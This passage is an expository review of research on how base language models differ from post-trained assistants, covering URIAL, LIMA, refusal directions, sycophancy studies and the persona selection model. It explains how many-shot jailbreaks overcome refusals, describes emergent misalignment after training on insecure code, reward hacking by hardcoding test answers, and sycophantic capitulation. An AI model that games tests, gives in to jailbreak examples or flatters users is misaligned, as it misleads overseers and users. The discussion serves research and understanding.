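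0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22.

Suppose the prompt instead presents the same words as a forum post, with a title and username, and ends with "First reply:". The next speaker is now someone other than the person asking. It might be a gardener with advice (probability 0.6), someone with the same problem (0.25) or a joker (0.15). If these speakers give useful advice 90%, 20% and 0% of the time, respectively, the overall probability of useful advice rises to 0.59.

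In the third version, the prompt is a transcript of a radio programme on which a horticulturist answers listeners' questions, and it ends just after the horticulturist's name. The model now assigns nearly all the probability to one speaker, whose role is to answer, so the chance that the continuation gives advice might be 0.95.

| Context | What probably comes next | Chance of useful advice |
|---|---|---|
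| Request alone | More details from the person asking | 22% |
| Forum post | A reply, which may be advice, sympathy or a joke | 59% |
| Dialogue with an expert | An explanation of how to water basil | 95% |

The model and its knowledge of basil are the same in all three cases. The horticulturist is human and might mention her own greenhouse, so a prompt can produce helpful behavior without producing an AI assistant.

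Real base models respond to bare requests roughly as the first case suggests. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four common patterns. The model repeats the question, invents more questions, adds background to the question, or gives an answer that people find incoherent or not very useful.

### Prompting with three styled examples

Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, reduces the assistant prompt to a general description of the assistant and three examples, 671 words in total. Each sample answer engages with the question, gives details, often as a numbered list, and ends with a friendly summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive.

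The test of the method used 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored helpfulness on 800 and ChatGPT scored safety on the other 200, both from 1 to 5. "Template only" means the prompt marked where the question ended and the answer should begin but gave no examples.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, template only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
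| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B base, template only | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

With URIAL, both base models scored slightly higher for helpfulness than their chat versions. The researchers modelled the sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, so the GPT judges, which come from the same company as ChatGPT, may have favoured that style. But human annotators agreed with the judges on 87.8% of paired comparisons, so that preference is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

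The safety scores without styled examples are very low. Perhaps a base model prompted only to write an answer gives harmful answers as readily as harmless ones because many of the writers it learned from would do the same. For the 7B model, most of the improvement in safety came when the description of the assistant and the styled examples were added. Harmlessness in these models therefore seems to depend more on the prompt than helpfulness does.

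Lin and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B chat write answers, then checked how its base model ranked each token given the question and the answer so far. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and were concentrated near the start of answers.

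This shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer in much the same way as a chat model. It doesn't show that the base model would have started the answer itself, because at each step it was given everything the chat model had written so far. In an answer of 250 tokens, about 20 would fall outside the base model's top three. If one of these is an early token that makes the text an answer instead of another question, the agreement on later tokens depends on the chat model having supplied it.

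### Where prompting falls short

Tests on more models gave less impressive results. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which scores a model's replies to a request and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first requests, compared with 8.96 for the post-trained version. On follow-ups, it scored 5.04, compared with 9.03.

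Base models do worse on follow-ups partly because URIAL contains only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on follow-ups, but its instruct version scored 7.73. A prompted character may handle situations that its examples don't cover less well than a trained one does.

The researchers also found that base models need examples less than URIAL's success suggests. When the program always chose the most probable next token and penalised repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first requests with no examples, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. Its score depended much more on these settings than the instruct model's did. The most probable continuation of a request may therefore be a fairly good answer even if many samples would stray from it.

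Zhao and colleagues then changed the examples to see which parts mattered.

| Examples given to Mistral 7B | First-request score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.52 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 |
| Each answer paired with the wrong question | 5.04 |
| Questions with correct answers | 6.99 |

Examples with only answers worked almost as well as examples with both questions and answers. The examples apparently had to show the model what sort of text to write, but not how an answer relates to a question. A list of unanswered questions made the model's responses worse, probably because the most natural continuation of such a list is another question.

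### Training on a thousand examples, or only on answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on just 1,000 requests and answers. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while post-training teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

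Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. Zhou and colleagues found that good answers on the first two sites already resembled those of a helpful AI, whereas popular Reddit replies were often sarcastic or joking. Much of the training data was therefore ordinary human help, though the researchers filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person so that it would sound less like a particular person.

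People rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 requests, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. The researchers examined 50 answers more closely and judged half to be excellent and six to be failures. LIMA's training set included 13 examples that partly or fully refused a request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

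LIMA's questions turned out to be largely unnecessary. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on LIMA's answers alone and compared each with a model trained on both questions and answers. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama 2 7B wins | OLMo 7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
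| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which question, so the base models must have learned most of that connection already. Hewitt and colleagues found that the Llama base model assigned a higher probability to an instruction's real answer than to an answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. However, the base model gave all of these answers a lower probability than some other kind of text.

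The models trained on poems still wrote recipes and biographies when asked. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that very simple changes would be enough to make a base model follow instructions, so they wrote three rules by hand. One gradually raises the probability of ending the text, one penalises repetition, and one changes the probabilities of 15 words, such as "I" and "should". With these rules applied to its predictions, the base Llama model won 24.4% of comparisons.

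Instruction data in pretraining could explain some of this for Llama 2, whose training text is not public. This is less likely for OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include such data. The prompts labeled the two turns "user" and "assistant", but meaningless labels gave similar results.

### How superficial the change is

These results use a fairly low standard: whether a model answers at all and how much people like the answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares training on 1,000 LIMA examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task examples gave much better results on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. A thousand examples of polite answers may be enough to make an assistant pleasant, but not to make it good at tasks like these.

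Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis more precise. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ on task T.

A prompt, a set of training examples and a change to the parameters all count as parts of such a program, so we can compare their sizes. As plain text, URIAL's 671-word prompt takes up about 4 kilobytes, and LIMA's 750,000 tokens of training examples take up perhaps 3 megabytes.

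They applied this measure to mathematics, translation and instruction following, using SmolLM3 3B and two Olmo 3 models. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. A base model could need megabytes or even gigabytes to reach its best performance, while the post-trained model reached the same level with a far shorter program. Post-training thus made existing abilities much easier to use. However, Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions, so some of its base model's ability on these tasks may not have come from ordinary text.

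The hypothesis also seems too strong as a description of what post-training changes inside a model. Laubrock found that the changes behind some judgments about a text involved early layers and affected the quality of the judgments, not just the format of the output. Post-training can build heavily on what a base model learned and still change more than its style.

### Refusing harmful requests

Base models refuse some harmful requests, as a helpful assistant sometimes must. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests and found a refusal rate of 48%. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base and chat models both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the content of the request.

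The requests were formatted to mark the next speaker as an assistant. Qwen received its usual chat format, Gemma a slightly altered one, and LLaMA the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". An assistant is a character who is reasonably likely to refuse. One commenter pointed out that a base model would probably portray a henchman as having fewer scruples. The lack of an assistant label may also help explain why Lin and colleagues' template, which marked only a question and an answer, led to such low safety scores, although the models and scoring were different.

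The experimenters then tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. They computed a refusal direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the same subtraction as for a persona vector. Adding this direction to a base model's activations made it refuse over 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base or the chat model. It also made the model refuse harmless requests.

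They also removed the direction, using

h ← h − (h · r) r

where h is the activation and r the refusal direction scaled to length 1. For example, if h is (2, 1) and r is (0.8, 0.6), then h · r is 2.2 and the new activation is (0.24, −0.32), which has no component along r. In Qwen and Gemma, this almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Together, the two tests are good evidence that chat training strengthened a mechanism these base models already had.

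LLaMA 1 was different. Directions from the base and chat models could both induce refusals in it, but removing them did not stop it from refusing. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's direction often produced what the experimenters call incompetent refusals, in which the speaker claims not to understand or to be unable to help.

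Pythia 12B, another model older than ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only "User" and "Assistant" labels. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Without the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, it is hard to tell whether the description made Pythia more cautious or just less useful.

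These older models refuse too, so assistant text in the training data explains refusal itself less well than it explains the chatbot-like style of the newer models' refusals, and perhaps the shared direction. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable, and other differences in the data could matter. Commenters noted that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data and that Qwen 2, the successor to the Qwen model tested, had been trained on synthetic text and instructions.

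*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides more controlled evidence that pretraining text can change how a base model handles harmful material. Before any fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful completions succeeded 9.9% of the time with an ordinary base model, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% for two versions whose pretraining included reflections on safety.

### The dispute over sycophancy

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or giving in to them without good reason, can also make a model less helpful. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models agreed strongly with users' stated opinions even before any training on human feedback. If so, a base model would already predict sycophantic responses from an assistant.

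The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found this result startling and repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. In one example of the format, a researcher named Alice says she disagrees with a claim about her field, gives a few details about herself and asks whether the claim is right. The prompt offers "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree" and ends with "Assistant:". The prompt doesn't show whether this assistant tends to agree with people, so a well-calibrated model should be rather uncertain.

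OpenAI's base models showed little sycophancy. On this measure, 50% would mean no preference for the user's view. The original davinci model favoured that view 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%. A commenter reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two of OpenAI's post-trained models were clearly sycophantic.

The discussion ruled out some simple explanations. Perez suggested the two teams might have scored answers differently, but Perez's method gave nearly the same results on OpenAI's models. Adding "I believe the best answer is" to the prompt, as Anthropic had done, moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic's model had absorbed the fourteen-conversation prompt through extra training, but the original paper's description suggested an ordinary base model. The disagreement may come from differences in the training text,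 which neither company has published.

Newer tests with open models haven't settled the matter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) used the same kind of opinion questions on three base models and found agreement rates of 71–72%. Unlike nostalgebraist's test, it covered politics and philosophy as well as language research, had the models write out their answers, and discarded unclear ones. Any of these choices could have raised the rate. The models are also more recent, and one of them, Olmo 3, had seen instructions in midtraining.

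### Why the format matters

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that "sycophancy" covers both deferring to a claim that appears in the prompt before the model answers and giving up an answer after the user objects. They compared base and post-trained versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions.

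For deference, they measured how much a claim reduced the model's lead for its own answer:

push = log(P(own answer) / P(claimed answer)) without the claim − the same quantity with the claim.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 0.5 and a wrong answer, B, a probability of 0.25. A's lead in log probability is ln 2, or about 0.7. If a user says "I think the answer is B" and this reduces the lead by 1, the model changes its answer. A post-trained model might start with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01, a lead of about 4.6, so reducing the lead by 3 would leave its answer unchanged. Counting changed answers would make the base model look more sycophantic, even though the user's opinion influenced the post-trained model three times as much.

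Every base model deferred to claims to some extent, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. But much of this effect came from the mention of an option and had little to do with respect for the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, and in base models it had about the same effect as the unreliable stranger's claim.

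In conversation, base models abandoned correct answers much less often than post-trained models did. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test usually abandoned no more than 20% of their answers, and almost none of those they held most firmly. Post-trained models abandoned far more, including over half of the answers they held loosely.

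Other conversational tests seem to contradict this, but their formats differ in important ways.

| Test | What the base model responds to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | An objection without reasons to its own correct answer | Usually changes 20% or fewer |
| Yang and colleagues | Increasingly detailed rebuttals of its own correct answer | Changes 59–78% |
| Huang and Cai | Disagreement with a verdict the researchers wrote for it | Often gives way before post-training |

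The rebuttals in the second test include justifications and citations, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to apparent evidence. Base models also produced more malformed replies, which makes the scores less reliable. In the third test, the model didn't choose the first verdict, so it may have had little reason to continue as someone who believed it. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, the average probability that the verdict would change was 46% even after a neutral remark.

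Even when a base model gives in to pressure as often as its released version, the two may do so on different questions. Huang and Cai found that, after accounting for answers that changed without any pressure, most base models' behaviour did little to predict which questions the released model would give in on. Much of this pattern formed during post-training, and models trained from the same base by different methods gave in on different questions. So a base model's sycophancy score is weak evidence that the finished assistant inherited a particular sycophantic habit from it.

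## Is helpfulness inherent to language models?

Base models can write helpful characters, but they don't do so by default, and there is no good evidence that the networks themselves aim to help anyone. Whether helpfulness is "inherent" therefore depends on whether the word refers to what a model can write, what it usually writes, or what it aims to do. People who argue that helpfulness is not inherent usually point out that base models have no AI Assistant character. This is fairly good evidence about how base models usually write, but not about what they have learned.

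### The argument from absence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A base model can write as many different characters.
2. The AI Assistant is not one of them.
3. A chatbot's helpfulness is a trait of the Assistant.
4. Therefore, post-training created that helpfulness, and it is not inherent to language models.

The essay *llms roleplay characters*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the clearest published version of premise 2. According to the essay, the first proper chatbot had "literally no training data about the persona we were asking it to playact". Its training text included fictional robots, but these could usually do more than reply to chats, and they often spoke in a stiff, scientific way. The essay limits this claim to the first chatbot, since today's models are trained on a lot of text about language models. In *jan s shortform*, a forum user called Jan attributes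 a similar premise to nostalgebraist.

Marks and colleagues accept versions of the other two premises. They think pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that the Assistant's traits largely explain how a chatbot behaves. But they would probably reject premise 2, because they count real and fictional AI systems among those characters.

None of these writers concludes that helpfulness is not inherent to language models. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short web version of the work by Marks and colleagues, comes closest when it calls a base model's performance of the Assistant "pure roleplay". But it adds that the role is deeply rooted in human-like characters from pretraining.

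Premise 2 is doubtful for recent models, some of which call themselves GPT or Claude when the prompt looks like a chat. But even if it were true, the conclusion would not follow. A novelist who has written about patient nurses and fishermen can give the same patience to her first lighthouse keeper. Similarly, a base model could lack the Assistant and still have learned from doctors, teachers and librarians what helping someone involves. To rule this out, premise 3 would have to be that helpfulness belongs only to the Assistant, which is plainly false.

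*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes the opposing view that if post-training selects and refines a character the model has already learned, the base model should contain all the ingredients of the Assistant. The strong form of this view is that studying the base model would be enough to understand everything the finished assistant does. A weaker position is that a base model has the ingredients but rarely combines them.

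### Four meanings of "inherent"

| Helpfulness is inherent if | What the argument from absence shows |
|---|---|
| It is in the weights (the model's parameters) before post-training | Very little, because a base model's many characters include helpful people |
| The model shows it by default | That it probably isn't inherent, since many kinds of speaker are possible |
| It is a goal of the network itself | Little directly, though the variety of characters counts against any such goal |
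| Text prediction produces it whatever the corpus | Nothing directly, because the premises concern existing models |

Base models can write many characters, which counts against the conclusion that helpfulness is not in their weights. Steering makes them write as therapists and consultants, and a suitable prompt makes them answer requests well, so they must have learned a good deal about helping.

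The argument succeeds for default behaviour, but it hardly needs the claim that the Assistant is missing from base models. A base model could know ChatGPT's manner perfectly and still continue a bare request as a forum post, because many speakers are plausible in that context and not all of them are helpful.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives evidence that a model can learn values in pretraining without showing them much. At the end of pretraining, a model whose training data had included reflections on the desired values from the start scored 52.1% on a test of those values. An ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Most of the gap appeared only after post-training designed to attach the values to the assistant. The reflections did seem to have some effect earlier, as the first model scored about 3.9 points lower for misalignment on another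 test throughout pretraining.

If the network itself had a goal, that goal would affect its output no matter who was speaking. In the coin-toss test, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no preference that held across speakers. Premise 3 concerns a character's traits, so it doesn't bear on this question for base models.

The last meaning is the easiest to reject. A model trained only on chess games or weather station readings would learn nothing about helping people. It would also learn nothing about cruelty, grief or English grammar, so almost nothing is inherent in this sense. A more useful version would be limited to large and varied collections of human writing. People explain, advise and answer one another in nearly all such collections, so a good predictor would probably learn what helpfulness looks like from any of them.

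### What the persona selection model claims

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave a detailed account of how a base model's characters give rise to an assistant. They call it the persona selection model and credit its ideas to Andreas, janus, nostalgebraist and others.

Marks and colleagues claim that pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, which includes several hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. In their account, post-training provides evidence about which hypothesis is right, but the model still has a distribution afterwards, so the prompt can affect which version of the Assistant appears. They also claim that the best way to predict a chatbot's behavior is to ask what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

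Suppose that h is a hypothesis about the Assistant, and that post-training teaches the model to give the answer y to the request x. The update is

new P(h) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For example, a base model might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a helpful Assistant. If each training answer is twice as likely to come from a helpful Assistant as from any other kind, the odds are about even after ten answers. After 20, they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. A character can therefore be very rare in a base model and still become dominant with little training.

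However, a character with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero no matter how many examples follow. If the Assistant is absent from a base model in this sense, post-training can't produce it only by selecting among existing characters. Post-training would have to build the Assistant, perhaps from traits the model learned from other characters.

Marks and colleagues think post-training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it, and teaches it new skills, such as the syntax for using Anthropic's software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knows. They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that the model always stays in character, or that it portrays the Assistant accurately. They also leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything a chatbot does.

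### The evidence for persona selection

The best evidence comes from training that changes a model much more broadly than the examples would suggest. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code, after which it also expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if training examples are evidence about the speaker. Someone who uses old bird names probably lives in the past, and someone who slips security flaws into another person's code may mean harm.

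One objection is that persona selection could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if the model had stayed kind, that might have seemed to confirm the theory too. An invented example shows why this is only partly right. Of 1,000 programmers, suppose that 900 are careful, 99 are careless and one is malicious, and that they add a flaw unasked 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. Among programmers who have just added a flaw, the malicious share is

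0.9 / (9 + 29.7 + 0.9) ≈ 2.3%.

This share is still small, but 23 times the original 0.1%. The theory therefore predicts that malice will become more common but remain unusual. However, predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than explanations made afterwards.

The evidence from inoculation prompting is harder to dismiss. When researchers changed the requests in the training data so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. The code was identical, so the difference probably came from what it implied about its author. Helpful answers may generalise in the same way, which would help explain why Zhou and colleagues could make a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples.

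A description of the Assistant can also change its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Some chatbot mistakes also suggest that the Assistant draws on human characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. This is weak evidence, since most explanations written by people use similar phrases. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that claim, so the model probably used details from human life where the Assistant character was unspecified.

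Studies of activations fit this picture, since many features that describe characters in pretraining text are also active when the Assistant speaks. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotional content equally well in base and instruct models, and presents this as direct support for persona selection. The result shows that knowledge of emotion predates post-training. But the result would be the same if post-training had built a new character that used this knowledge, so it doesn't distinguish between selecting a character and building one.

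### Whether the network has aims of its own

The persona selection model leaves open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other extreme, the network is more like an operating system that runs a simulation of the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

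This difference affects how far we should trust a chatbot's helpfulness. If the network is a shoggoth, helping may be a means to some other end. If it is a neutral simulator, there is no hidden agent, and the main question is whether the Assistant itself has good intentions.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training teaches the network a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, if a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging, although none of the characters wants attention. The chatbot as a whole could then be manipulative even if every character sincerely meant to help.

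There is a plausible reason to expect that most goal-directed behaviour comes from characters. Post-training mainly teaches the network to produce conversation that a knowledgeable and ethical person could produce, and the network can already write such characters. Adapting this ability is probably easier than learning a new kind of agency. But agency doesn't have to come from characters, since networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning.

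Outside the chat format, post-trained models usually write much like base models, which is evidence against a shoggoth that constantly pursues its own goals. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a heading and the first step of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject at the second step, even though the text was not a conversation.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that instruct models' preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones also affects how they predict the user's words. This preference was small or nearly absent in base models and emerged through post-training in several model families. It was stronger in larger models, and narrow fine-tuning could change it without training on any user turns. Nguyen concludes that post-training does more than install a shallow assistant character.

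Marks and colleagues accept that their similar findings count against the most extreme version of the view that a post-trained model is purely a predictor. They suggest that the network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. Either way, any preference the network has for harmless outcomes seems to have come mostly from post-training.

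### *The void* and the underspecified Assistant

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that the first assistants were underspecified. The network had to predict a character that no existing text described, and the instructions and training for being helpful, honest and harmless constrained that character only lightly. More of its personality emerged later, as text about AI assistants entered the training data of new models.

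*Signifier flotation devices* (2025), a blog post that draws on the essay, traces the character to the 2021 prompt by Askell and colleagues. They wanted to use language models to study the alignment of hypothetical future AI, not to design a consumer product. The post therefore describes the Assistant as a science-fiction robot, and a conversation with a chatbot as a story that the user and the model write together.

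This history supports the argument from absence less than it seems to. Helpfulness was one of the few traits the Assistant had from the beginning, because the fourteen conversations in the 2021 prompt demonstrated it. They left out much else, such as what the Assistant enjoys or how it feels about being switched off. The model had to fill these gaps from other sources, but it could learn how to be helpful from many people.

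In the comments on nostalgebraist's essay, Richard Ngo points out that human identities also start out underspecified. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and gradually work it out. By this reasoning, helpfulness would not be artificial just because it started as a brief description. Another commenter, Chris Leong, notes that developers now describe the assistant character in much more detail, leaving less of it to chance.

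Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, is partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character. They list traits that rarely appear in fiction, including comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Helpfulness is not on the list, and developers may not need to invent it the way they might need to invent a good attitude to being copied.

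### Whether post-training builds something new

In *jan s shortform*, Jan objects that *the void* underestimates post-training. The view that post-training only adjusts the base model seems to rest on the claims that post-training is short and that users can easily push a chatbot out of character. Jan thinks post-training is no longer short and doubts that pushing a chatbot out of character is as easy as people suggest. Jan argues that a network develops new circuitry with enough reinforcement learning. In Jan's example, when a user asks about restaurants in San Francisco's Mission district, the relevant circuit concerns restaurants and the Mission, and there is no sign that the network is predicting what a helpful AI would say.

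In the same discussion, nostalgebraist replied that published research has found representations of the Assistant that affect behaviour. For example, training on ordinary documents that imply facts about the Assistant makes it behave accordingly. There is less reason to expect the network to represent itself as a predictor, since knowing that a language model is writing the Assistant's words hardly helps to predict them. Another participant doubted that current methods could distinguish the two accounts. The restaurant example is weak evidence because a person recommending a restaurant would also think mainly about restaurants.

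*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are generating text themselves. The paper interprets this ability as recognition of the Assistant, because post-training mainly shapes that character. A base model might therefore have learned what helpful people are like without treating any of them as itself.

In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, evhub makes a different case for the importance of post-training. If a model has only a good and a bad persona, writing about dangerous AI might shift their relative weights by a couple of bits, but evhub expects post-training to shift them far more. Two bits change the odds by a factor of four, which two extra training answers would offset in the worked example above. Vivek Hebbar replies that real training may be too unlike Bayesian updating for such arguments to work.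 Experiments by Tice and colleagues partly support both sides, since post-training narrowed but did not close the gap between their most and least aligned models.

In the same comments, Sam Marks made a point similar to evhub's, that more positive writing about AI might help a bit but post-training would probably matter more. In 2026, Marks and colleagues recommended adding good AI role models to training data. The two positions are compatible, but the later one puts more weight on what a model learns before post-training.

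Marks and colleagues also concede part of the critics' case. A few features appear only after post-training, and it is unclear whether they extend the Assistant or represent something built from scratch. Other evidence on new abilities is mixed. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles did seem to acquire new skills. Marks and colleagues expect that larger post-training runs could produce more agency that doesn't come from characters. As of February 2026, they had not noticed their model becoming less useful despite the growth of post-training during 2025, though they had not measured this.

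The critics may be right that post-training creates new circuits, but helpfulness may not originate there. New circuits for using tools or solving chess puzzles would make an assistant more useful, but the base model could already have had the idea of being useful to someone. Post-training most clearly adds consistency, so that the same helpful character answers nearly every request.

### The same reasoning applied to cruelty

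Base models can also write cruel characters, and Olmo 3 had a usable direction for evil almost from the start of pretraining. Few people would call cruelty inherent to language models on this evidence. By the same reasoning, the ability to write helpful characters is not enough to make helpfulness inherent.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues summarise their results as "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume." They tested evil, not helpfulness, so anyone who cites this as evidence that helpfulness is inherent would have a stronger case for saying that evil is inherent.

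Helpfulness might still be more common than cruelty. People who answer questions in public usually try to help, at least on sites meant for that, so a question makes a helpful speaker more likely. Evil was rare in what the Olmo 3 base model wrote from neutral openings, but no one has measured helpfulness on the same scale. Any tendency toward helpfulness also depends on the training text. For example, a model trained mainly on joking Reddit replies would probably give fewer useful answers.

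Another possible difference is that helpfulness relies on knowledge, which training on prediction rewards. A model needs to know some medicine to continue a good medical answer, but it needs the same knowledge to write a competent poisoner. The training teaches skills without favouring kind uses over cruel ones. A base model that answers a dangerous question because answers usually follow questions is helpful only in a limited sense.

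Helpfulness and malice are both easy to bring out. A few good examples can make a base model act as an assistant, while narrow training on insecure code can make an assistant malicious. The two traits therefore seem to differ in degree. A base model is probably more likely to help than to hurt someone who asks a question, but this reflects what people write rather than a commitment to helping within the network.

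### How firmly an assistant holds on to helpfulness

On the persona selection account, a trait's stability depends on how much probability the model assigns to the Assistant having it, compared with the strength of the evidence against it in the prompt. Whether the trait was present from early in pretraining or became dominant through post-training doesn't by itself determine how stable it is.

Many-shot jailbreaks exploit this. An attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the Assistant answers harmful requests, then adds a real one. Suppose post-training has left odds of a million to one that the Assistant refuses such requests, and each invented exchange is ten times as likely if the Assistant complies with everything. Six exchanges make the odds even, and nine make compliance 1,000 times as likely as refusal. These numbers are made up, but they show how enough examples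 can overcome a strong expectation. The Assistant becomes too obliging, which shows that answering every request is not the same as being helpful in a broader sense.

Lu and colleagues found that instruct models can also drift from the Assistant into harmful or bizarre behaviour during a conversation, and that movement along the Assistant Axis predicts this drift.

Later training can weaken good character too. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Sam Marks warned that developers will probably reward bad behaviour by accident, for example when a model passes a programming test by writing the expected answers into its code. If training examples are evidence about the Assistant, a model might learn from such rewards that the Assistant cheats, which could affect how it treats users in other situations. Marks suggested either improving oversight or making clear to the model during training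 that the shortcut is acceptable.

Helpfulness may also depend on the chat format more than harmlessness does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided continuing the anthrax instructions even outside a conversation, but Claude Opus 4.6 didn't write the poem about cats when the request lacked chat markers. These are single examples from two different models, and text without chat markers isn't clearly a request to the model. Nguyen's results also concern harmlessness, and no comparable study has tested whether a preference for being helpful spreads beyond the Assistant's turns. A direct test would have an instruct model and its base model each write stories about two strangers, one of whom needs help, and check whether the other offers it more often in the instruct model's stories.
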